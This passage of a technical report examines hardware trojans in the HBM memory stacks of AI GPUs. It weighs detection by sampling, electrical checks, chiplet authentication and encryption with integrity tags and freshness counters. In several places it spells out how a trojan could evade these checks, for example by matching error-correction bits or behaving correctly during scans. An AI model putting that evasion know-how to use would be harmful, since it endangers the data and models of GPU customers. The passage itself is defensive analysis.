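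These results are encouraging for the compute die and SK hynix's HBM4 base die, both of which TSMC makes from other companies' designs. But the two dies use finer processes than any in the Bochum study, where accuracy was already declining at 28 nanometres.

The method is much less useful for detecting a trojan added by the memory company's own engineers. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design contains no trojan when it leaves the design house, but in this case the trojan would be in the design and the chip would match it. NVIDIA has no layout of its own to compare the chip against, so an analyst would have to work out what every block of an unfamiliar die does and judge whether it belongs there. Commercial laboratories already take HBM apart, as in TechInsights' *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X HBM Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, but they do so to learn how the stack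 is built. Searching for a few thousand suspicious transistors would be far more work.

### What a sample can show

Destructive inspection ruins the part, so it can only cover a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining it with "cut-and-choose", in which the buyer picks parts at random to inspect and uses the rest. The supplier can't know in advance which parts the buyer will pick.

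This works well if every part has the trojan, and badly if only a few do. Suppose 1 in 1,000 stacks is modified and a laboratory destroys 100 at random. The chance that a given stack is clean is 0.999, so the chance of finding at least one bad stack is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. That assumes the laboratory always recognizes a trojan when it has one under the microscope. At the Bochum study's detection rate of 37 in 40, the chance falls to about 8.8%, so the size of the sample matters much more here than the quality of the microscope.

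To reach a 95% chance, the laboratory would have to destroy about 3,000 stacks, the number in 375 GPUs worth perhaps $10 million.

An attacker can make the share even smaller. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that uses a separate mask to put a trojan into only some of the chips in a batch. For base dies, the smallest convenient number to alter is one wafer's worth, or roughly 500. That would be 1 in 26,000 of the 13 million stacks that SK hynix might supply for a year's Rubin GPUs.

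| Share of stacks modified | 10 inspected | 100 inspected | 3,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1 in 26,000 (one wafer) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 11% |

Keeping modified stacks rare is expensive and difficult for the attacker, though. An extra set of masks probably costs millions of dollars, and the attacker then has to steer one wafer's worth of stacks to the right customer through an assembly line run by another company. An attacker who can't do this has to modify many more stacks, which makes sampling more likely to find one. Sampling also provides some deterrence, because a single confirmed find would be ruinous for the supplier.

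Factory tests can cover every HBM stack, but they won't activate a malicious circuit that has a rare trigger. Destructive inspection under a microscope doesn't require the circuit to be active, though only a few stacks can be examined this way.

### Electrical comparison with trusted parts

A cheaper kind of check falls between these two, measuring a chip's power use or timing and looking for anything unusual. Thummala and colleagues propose one for microcontrollers. They train a neural network only on the power use of known-good devices, and it flags any device whose power use looks different. They see this as a middle tier for deciding which parts to examine more closely.

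A trojan in an HBM stack would be hard to detect from power draw. A stack draws tens of watts, so a dormant trojan that draws a milliwatt would change the total by about 0.003%, far less than the ordinary variation between trojan-free stacks. Zhang and colleagues found that stacking adds electrical noise, which makes detection harder still. The method also needs trusted parts for comparison. If the trojan is in the masks, every stack from that supplier has it, including the reference stacks.

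Comparing a chip with itself can avoid the need for a trusted part. In *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022) measure the delays of signal paths with the same shape, which manufacturing variation should affect equally. They report catching every trojan with a false alarm rate below 3%. This method might suit HBM, since a stack has many identical channels, but a designer could defeat it by putting the same trojan in every channel.

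A 3% false alarm rate is also high at this scale. If 1 stack in 1,000 is modified, a test that flags it will also flag up to 30 unmodified ones, so about 30 of every 31 alarms would be false. Across 13 million stacks, nearly 400,000 unmodified ones could be flagged for a closer inspection that destroys them.

*ChipletQuake* (2025) comes closest to a check that a compute die could run on its neighbours. It uses circuits on one chiplet, a die that a manufacturer combines with others in one package, to measure the impedance of the power wiring that all the chiplets share. This impedance changes when someone adds a circuit to a neighbouring chiplet or tampers with the interposer. The method needs no data connection to the other chiplets and no extra parts. *ChipletQuake* demonstrated that it can detect both kinds of change on chiplets made of reprogrammable logic.

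On a GPU, impedance measurement would be most useful for detecting tampering after assembly. A 2023 review, *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis*, cites a finding that even scratching a chiplet's surface changes its impedance. NVIDIA could record each GPU's impedance at the factory, and a later change would suggest that someone had opened the package. But if the HBM stack already contained a trojan at that point, the recorded value would include the trojan's effect.

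### Checks while the GPU runs

The compute die constantly exchanges data with the HBM, so it has many chances to detect problems. Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* explains that with every read, HBM3 uses two signals to report to the processor whether the data had no errors, one corrected error, several corrected errors, or uncorrectable errors. The memory can also scan itself for errors in the background, and the processor can collect the results through the test port.

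The memory's error reporting is very useful for spotting worn-out memory. But a malicious base die controls both the data and the error signals, so it can change data and still report no errors. The compute die's error correction is a separate check, but a trojan can pass it by changing the check bits to match the altered data.

The compute die could also write random data to HBM and read it back, as manufacturers and operators already do to find faults. A dormant trojan would pass this test, as it would in the factory. A trojan that only copies data would pass even while active. Run-time checks are therefore most likely to catch a trojan that corrupts data at random, which the operator would probably mistake for a faulty part.

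### Chiplets that prove their identity

Several research groups want to authenticate every chiplet in a package, and the 2023 survey reviews a few of their proposals. Vashistha and colleagues suggest imaging each chiplet with an electron microscope, which can take several hours per part, and keeping the images in a database. Deric and Holcomb propose using a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between chips and can therefore identify each chip. The survey calls this approach promising but notes that nobody has tested it thoroughly against tampering and probing.

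Other designs put a dedicated security chiplet in the package to attest to the other chiplets. Williams and colleagues object that a buyer who doesn't trust the factories can't rule out a trojan in the security chiplet itself. They add that the security chiplet can monitor only the traffic that reaches it, so a malicious chiplet can avoid detection by misbehaving elsewhere. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) reports that work has also begun on protecting the test ports by encrypting test access and checking its integrity.

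Authenticating HBM would require each stack to hold a secret key and use it to sign a challenge from the compute die. No memory company is publicly known to sell such a stack. Authentication would be a clear improvement on the device ID, because an assembler could no longer swap in a counterfeit that returned the right ID. It would not detect a trojan in the memory company's own design, because the sabotaged stack would be a genuine SK hynix, Samsung or Micron part with a genuine key.

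### Interposers with built-in monitors

The most ambitious proposal is the monitored interposer of Williams and colleagues. Besides blocking forbidden memory requests, its monitors can inspect the data and stop a chiplet from copying an encryption key into shared memory. Because the interposer labels each message with its sender, a malicious chiplet can't impersonate another.

Williams and colleagues argue that this need not be expensive. Moving the network and voltage regulators into the interposer cut the total silicon in their processor design by 18.5%, and the secured version used 3.2% less power than an ordinary one. But as of 2026 it is still a research design. They list secure boot and support for newer standard chiplet connections as future work, and no datacenter GPU is known to use such an interposer.

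Monitors that check requests also suit processors better than memory, because a conventional HBM stack never makes requests. If a stack secretly records the data it receives or returns data from the wrong address, the monitor has nothing to block, because the requests sent to the stack were legitimate.

Williams and colleagues suggest storing error-checking codes in a separate, trusted memory chiplet, where a malicious memory could not alter them to match its changes to the data. That would stop the simplest kind of tampering. But these codes use no secret key, and some changes to the data leave the check bits unchanged. With a typical code, flipping four well-chosen data bits is enough. The trusted chiplet would also need high bandwidth. With 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, a B200 reading at 8 TB/s would need another 1 TB/s of check bits, as much as a whole HBM stack supplies, and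 the customer would have to trust whoever made that memory.

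## What encrypting and authenticating HBM would change

If the compute die encrypted everything it wrote to HBM, a trojan in a stack would receive only ciphertext, even if every test had missed it. Encryption does little more than hide data, so the compute die would also need integrity tags to detect altered data and freshness checks to detect old data that a stack returns in place of new. Each of these adds overhead.

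### Encryption alone

*LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026), a proposal for speeding up confidential GPUs, notes that the memory encryption engine in Intel's server CPUs runs AES-XTS. XTS is an AES mode designed for storage.

A GPU could have the same kind of engine on its compute die. At boot the die would generate random keys, hold them in registers that nothing else can read, and erase them at reset. For every write, the engine would split the data into 16-byte blocks and turn each plaintext block P into a ciphertext block C:

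C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is AES encryption with one secret key. T, called the tweak, is a 16-byte mask that the engine computes from the block's address and a second secret key. On a read, the engine recomputes T and reverses the steps, so it stores nothing extra in HBM.

The tweak makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. But if the GPU writes the same data twice to one address, the ciphertext is the same both times, a property WireTap exploited in DDR memory. These repeats would reveal little about weights, which never change, but more about a buffer of user text. Four tokens fill a block, so an attacker who could also send prompts might match some of the ciphertext to text.

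Otherwise, encryption would defeat trojans designed to steal data. A trojan could still leak bits through a covert channel or pass them to a dishonest operator, but those bits would be ciphertext. Wiping memory between customers would no longer depend on the HBM stack carrying out the writes, because erasing the key would make any leftover data unreadable.

Encryption would also remove the most convenient trigger for a trojan, a chosen 16-byte pattern that a remote user puts in a prompt, because the base die would receive only AES output. Address patterns, elapsed time and heat would still work as triggers.

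All of this requires the encryption engine to stay on the compute die. NVIDIA's planned NVHBM moves the memory controller into the base die. If the engine moved with it, the keys and plaintext would be inside the part the encryption is supposed to protect against.

### What one flipped bit does

With plaintext HBM, a trojan can flip the top exponent bit of a BF16 weight and turn 0.01 into 3.4 × 10³⁶ without affecting the weights around it. AES-XTS encrypts that weight in a 16-byte block with seven others. If the trojan flips any bit of the block's ciphertext, the whole block decrypts to random-looking bytes, changing all eight weights.

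The exponent field of a random BF16 number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255. Values of 167 and above produce a number larger than 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), or something that isn't a valid number at all. The chance that this happens to at least one of the eight weights is

1 − (167 ÷ 256)⁸ ≈ 0.97.

The model would therefore almost certainly fail in an obvious way. The damage is harder to notice if the weights are 8-bit integers. Scrambling one block would turn its 16 weights into random values between −128 and 127, and a model with billions of weights would probably work much as before. A trojan that scrambled many blocks could gradually make the model worse.

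The attacker couldn't choose the new values in either case, so they couldn't insert a precise backdoor. But the GPU wouldn't detect the damage, because AES decrypts altered ciphertext just as it does the original, and the trojan can change the error-correction bits to match. Nertney and Mandakolathur make the same point about data on links, where encryption alone can leave "silent errors."

Counter mode, which GCM uses on the PCIe link, would protect HBM against tampering less well than XTS. Flipping a ciphertext bit flips the same plaintext bit, so a trojan without the key could corrupt the exponent exactly as it can today. Counter mode is safe against tampering only if the GPU also checks a tag.

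### Integrity tags

The tags would work like those on PCIe messages, except that the compute die would include each block's address in the tag calculation and store the tag in HBM with the block. A trojan couldn't compute a valid tag without the key, and a block copied from elsewhere in memory would fail the check.

Authentication tags can be short enough to fit in the space that memory already reserves for error correction. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode for TDX does this with a 28-bit tag for each 64-byte line. A forged line has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing. Even if a trojan could try once a minute, it would need around 500 years on average to succeed, and each failure would raise an error. With XTS encryption, a successful forgery would only put random data into one line.

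Short tags stored in the error-correction bits use no extra bandwidth, because the GPU reads those bits anyway, but they weaken error correction. If a memory has 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, a 64-byte line has 64 check bits, and a 28-bit tag would leave 36 for repairing faults. That is still enough to fix a single flipped bit, but it would fix fewer of the larger faults, so a company running 100,000 GPUs would see more crashes.

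A full-size 64-bit tag doesn't fit in that space, so it takes up ordinary memory and adds traffic. Its main advantage over a short tag is a far smaller chance of forgery. The short tag is probably good enough against a trojan that crashes the GPU on almost every forgery attempt.

Neither kind of tag detects a replay, because an old block still matches its old tag.

### Freshness

To detect replays, the compute die can count its writes to each block and include the count in the block's tag. Suppose the GPU writes part of one user's conversation to a block as version 7, then overwrites it with part of another user's as version 8. If the stack returns the old data, the compute die calculates the tag using 8 and finds a mismatch. The same check detects an ignored write the next time the GPU reads the block.

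A B300's 288 GB contains 4.5 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so the counters would take up tens of gigabytes and have to go in HBM, protected by a Merkle tree. With eight entries per node, the tree has eleven levels, and only the top one has to stay on the die. In the worst case, a data read would require ten more reads. Keeping the upper levels in about 10 MB of cache would reduce that to four.

The extra data takes up a lot of memory too. *MGX* (2020), a memory protection design for AI accelerators, reports that version numbers in Intel's SGX add 11% to storage and bandwidth. Tags and the tree add more, and Yang and Jog write that SGX reserves a quarter of its protected memory for such data. On a B300, storing 8 bytes of tag and 8 bytes of counters and tree for every 64 bytes of data would leave about 230 GB for the customer.

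AI workloads should allow a scheme with less overhead. A model's weights are written once, when the software loads them, so a whole 2 MB page could share a counter. A B300 has about 144,000 such pages, and 8-byte counters for all of them would take just over 1 MB, which fits on the compute die and needs no integrity tree. But changing one block would mean re-encrypting the whole page, which would be slow for data that changes in small pieces. The KV cache, though, mostly grows by adding new entries.

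In *MGX*, the accelerator uses this regularity to work out version numbers from the program it is running. Na, Lee and colleagues compress the counters for GPU memory in *Common Counters*. Freshness protection for AI could therefore add much less overhead than SGX's figures suggest, but nobody has built it into a GPU with HBM.

### What each level does to a trojan

The table shows what would happen to each payload. All of them work against today's plaintext HBM.

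| Payload | Encryption alone | Encryption and tags | Encryption, tags and freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Fails, except that repeated values show | Same | Fails, and counters hide repeated values |
| Altering data | Causes random damage, undetected | GPU detects it | GPU detects it |
| Returning data from another address | Produces random data, undetected | GPU detects it | GPU detects it |
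| Replaying old data | Works | Works | GPU detects it |
| Ignoring writes | Works | Works | GPU detects it at the next read |
| Failing on cue | Works | Works | Works |
| Watching access patterns | Works | Works | Works |

Tags and freshness checks make it slightly easier to disable a GPU, because a single bad block is enough to stop the program. A crash is usually better than wrong answers, and it leaves evidence. An ordinary memory fault would also cause the check to fail, so one failure wouldn't prove tampering, but failures clustered in one supplier's stacks could make a company suspicious.

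Access patterns would remain visible because DRAM needs an address to find data. For a simple model, they reveal little more than how busy the GPU is. Many recent models, however, consist of groups of weights called experts and use only a few for each token. In one that NVIDIA uses for benchmarks, about 17 billion of 397 billion weights are active at a time. The choice of experts depends on the text, and a trojan could see which ones the GPU reads. Hiding this requires many decoy reads. Yang and Jog cite BOLT, which uses HBM to help hide access patterns, but BOLT relies on the HBM being trustworthy.

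### What exists today

On server CPUs, Intel's TDX can add short authentication tags to encrypted memory, while AMD's confidential VMs encrypt memory without tags. The original SGX on Intel's consumer chips provided encryption, authentication and replay protection. Chrapek and colleagues found that language models on a single-processor setup ran 3–7% slower in a TDX VM than in an ordinary VM, and identified memory encryption as a major cause.

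Intel's Xeon Max is a server CPU with HBM in its package. Yang and Jog suggest that its HBM could be trusted without encryption, as on a GPU. This is their research assumption, not a description of how Intel protects the chip.

NVIDIA's programming documentation adds little to its release notes on how the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition protects its GDDR7 memory. The data structure for controlling memory encryption, *nvmlDramEncryptionInfo_v1_t*, contains only a version number and an on/off state. The nvidia-smi manual includes a warning that error correction can reduce available memory by several percent, but no similar warning for encryption. The card most likely uses encryption alone, perhaps with a short tag, because full-size tags or counters would take up a noticeable amount of memory. Customers who need to know can ask NVIDIA.

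**Other AI accelerators.** Graphcore's IPU keeps its main memory on the processor die, so it doesn't have to trust HBM. Researchers at Microsoft and Graphcore designed experimental extensions that keep data encrypted everywhere outside that chip. But an IPU holds less than 1 GB on the die, so a large model would need hundreds of them. No maker of an HBM-based accelerator appears to advertise authentication tags or replay protection for its HBM.

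*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, notes that many GPU prototypes built without vendor hardware support leave data in GPU memory as plaintext. Yuan (2021) proposed a design that draws the trust boundary at the GPU chip and gives each section of the memory system an encryption engine, caches for counters and tags, and a register for the root of the integrity tree. Yuan argued that even stacked memory needs this protection because Rowhammer can alter its contents, whereas Yang and Jog cite the lack of any known Rowhammer attack on GPU HBM as a reason to trust it. Neither argument addresses a trojan in the HBM, which wouldn't need Rowhammer to alter data.

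*LÆGIS* would make GPU security depend more on HBM. In current confidential GPUs, the CPU and GPU must agree on each IV in order, which slows down programs that move pages between CPU and GPU memory as they run. Yang and Jog propose storing the IVs in HBM so that the CPU can encrypt pages in advance. In their simulations, this made programs 2.2 times as fast on average with default settings. The design needs no tree because it assumes the HBM can be trusted. A malicious stack that returned an old IV might cause the GPU to encrypt two pages with the same key and IV, which would expose data on the PCIe link too.

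### Measured overheads

*SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) reports the worst published slowdown from encrypting GPU memory, 45–54% for matrix multiplication in simulation. The slowdown is mostly due to having too few encryption engines. The simulated GPU had six, with a combined speed of only 48 GB/s, far below its memory bandwidth. Counter mode did no better than direct encryption because fetching the counters used more bandwidth.

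Blackwell's confidential mode already slows models down, even though it leaves HBM in plaintext. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1.0–7.5% on a B300 server across 14 test settings. The headline claim of 98% of normal performance holds in only two of them, and the average loss is just under 4%. Nobody has measured how much more HBM encryption would slow models down. With enough engines, encryption and short authentication tags might add very little, because GPUs run so many threads that a few extra nanoseconds per read hardly matter.

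### Scrambling the layout in software

NVIDIA would have to change the compute die to encrypt HBM, so customers can't add encryption to the GPUs they already have. Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, software that needs no new hardware and is meant to make stolen memory contents useless. It shuffles the loading order of a model's layers, scatters their 2 MB pages across physical memory, and fills idle PCIe capacity with dummy traffic to slow anyone copying data out.

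In tests, CloakLM protected well against a simple memory dump. With ordinary serving software, Jain and colleagues could reassemble up to 11 GB of a model from a dump in about eight hours by trying page orders until the model gave a known answer. With CloakLM, they couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in that time. Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and had no measurable effect on speed when done once every thousand or more steps. They ran the tests on L40S cards, which they describe as having HBM but which use GDDR6.

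CloakLM would be weak against a trojan in HBM, which can do more than copy the memory's contents. The GPU reads weights in nearly the same order for every token, so a base die that recorded the order of reads could work out which pages belong together. GPUs also normally keep their page tables, which map the scrambled layout, in HBM. Jain and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can read those tables from their threat model.

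The contents of each page also stay in plaintext. An attacker could still read a passage of a user's conversation within a scattered page and, if the model is a modified version of a public one, could match its pages to the original. CloakLM doesn't protect against tampering either. Jain and colleagues fairly describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

### Other ways to live with plaintext HBM

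NVIDIA could require memory companies to hand over the layouts of their base dies. Laboratories could then compare the finished chip with its design, which they can't do today, and NVIDIA's engineers could look for logic that has no clear purpose. The memory companies would resist, since the layouts are trade secrets and NVIDIA may become a competitor in base dies.

Using a second supplier offers limited protection, because each GPU usually has stacks from one company. If a GPU mixed stacks from two suppliers, neither company would receive the whole model, but either could still read fragments of prompts or damage the output. Stacks in one package also have to match closely in height and timing, so mixing them would be difficult.

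Customers can check for tampering themselves, most simply by periodically hashing the weights in HBM and comparing the result with a stored value. Reading all of a B200's memory takes about 23 milliseconds, so doing this every minute would use less than 0.05% of the memory's time. But a trojan could easily recognize such a long, orderly scan, return correct data while it runs, and return altered data afterwards.

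A better check uses the same data as the calculation itself. Suppose a layer multiplies the weights

(1 2)
(3 4)

by the inputs 5 and 6. The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The software has already added up each column of the weights, giving 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a trojan changes the 4 in the bottom row to a 5, the second output becomes 45 and the total is 62, so the check fails. For a matrix with thousands of rows, the extra work is tiny.

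A trojan could make two changes in the same column that cancel out in the sum. Multiplying each row by a secret random number before adding prevents this, as long as the secrets and sums stay out of HBM. Slalom, an older system that Chrapek and colleagues mention, uses a probabilistic method to protect calculations it sends to an untrusted GPU. GPUs round every result, so the software has to tolerate small differences, and small changes to the weights can pass this kind of check. The check also doesn't cover the KV cache or keep anything secret.

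Customers with small models could avoid HBM by running them on a CPU that encrypts its memory. Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX when serving Llama 2 7B to few users at a time. At 128 simultaneous requests, the two cost about the same. Using the CPU keeps plaintext away from the memory makers, but $159 boards have defeated its memory encryption, so it is a poor choice for a customer who distrusts the datacenter's operator.

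### Whether encryption only moves the trust

One objection to encrypting HBM is that the customer would still have to trust the compute die, which would hold the keys. NVIDIA designs the die, TSMC makes it, and a trojan in it could read everything.

Customers already have to trust the compute die, since it works on their plaintext whether or not HBM is encrypted. For a large fleet, encryption would reduce the number of companies that could read the data from five to two, though the memory companies could still make GPUs fail.

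The benefit of encryption depends on which companies are most likely to ship a trojan. If, for illustration, each of the five companies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of shipping one, encryption would cut the chance of at least one data-stealing trojan from about 0.5% to 0.2%. If NVIDIA and TSMC each had a 1 in 100 chance instead, it would fall only from about 2.3% to 2.0%. These figures may overstate the benefit, because an attacker who couldn't use the memory might target the compute die instead.

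The remaining trust is better placed in the compute die because NVIDIA can check the finished silicon against its own design. Attestation would also become more useful, since customers could see from the signed report that memory encryption was on.

The encryption engine would add new risks. A flawed random number generator could make the keys guessable without any visible sign in the GPU's behaviour. A trojan in the base die might try to recover the keys from the engine's power use or electromagnetic signals. NVIDIA would have to design against both, but exploiting either would be much harder than reading plaintext from wires that already run into the stack.
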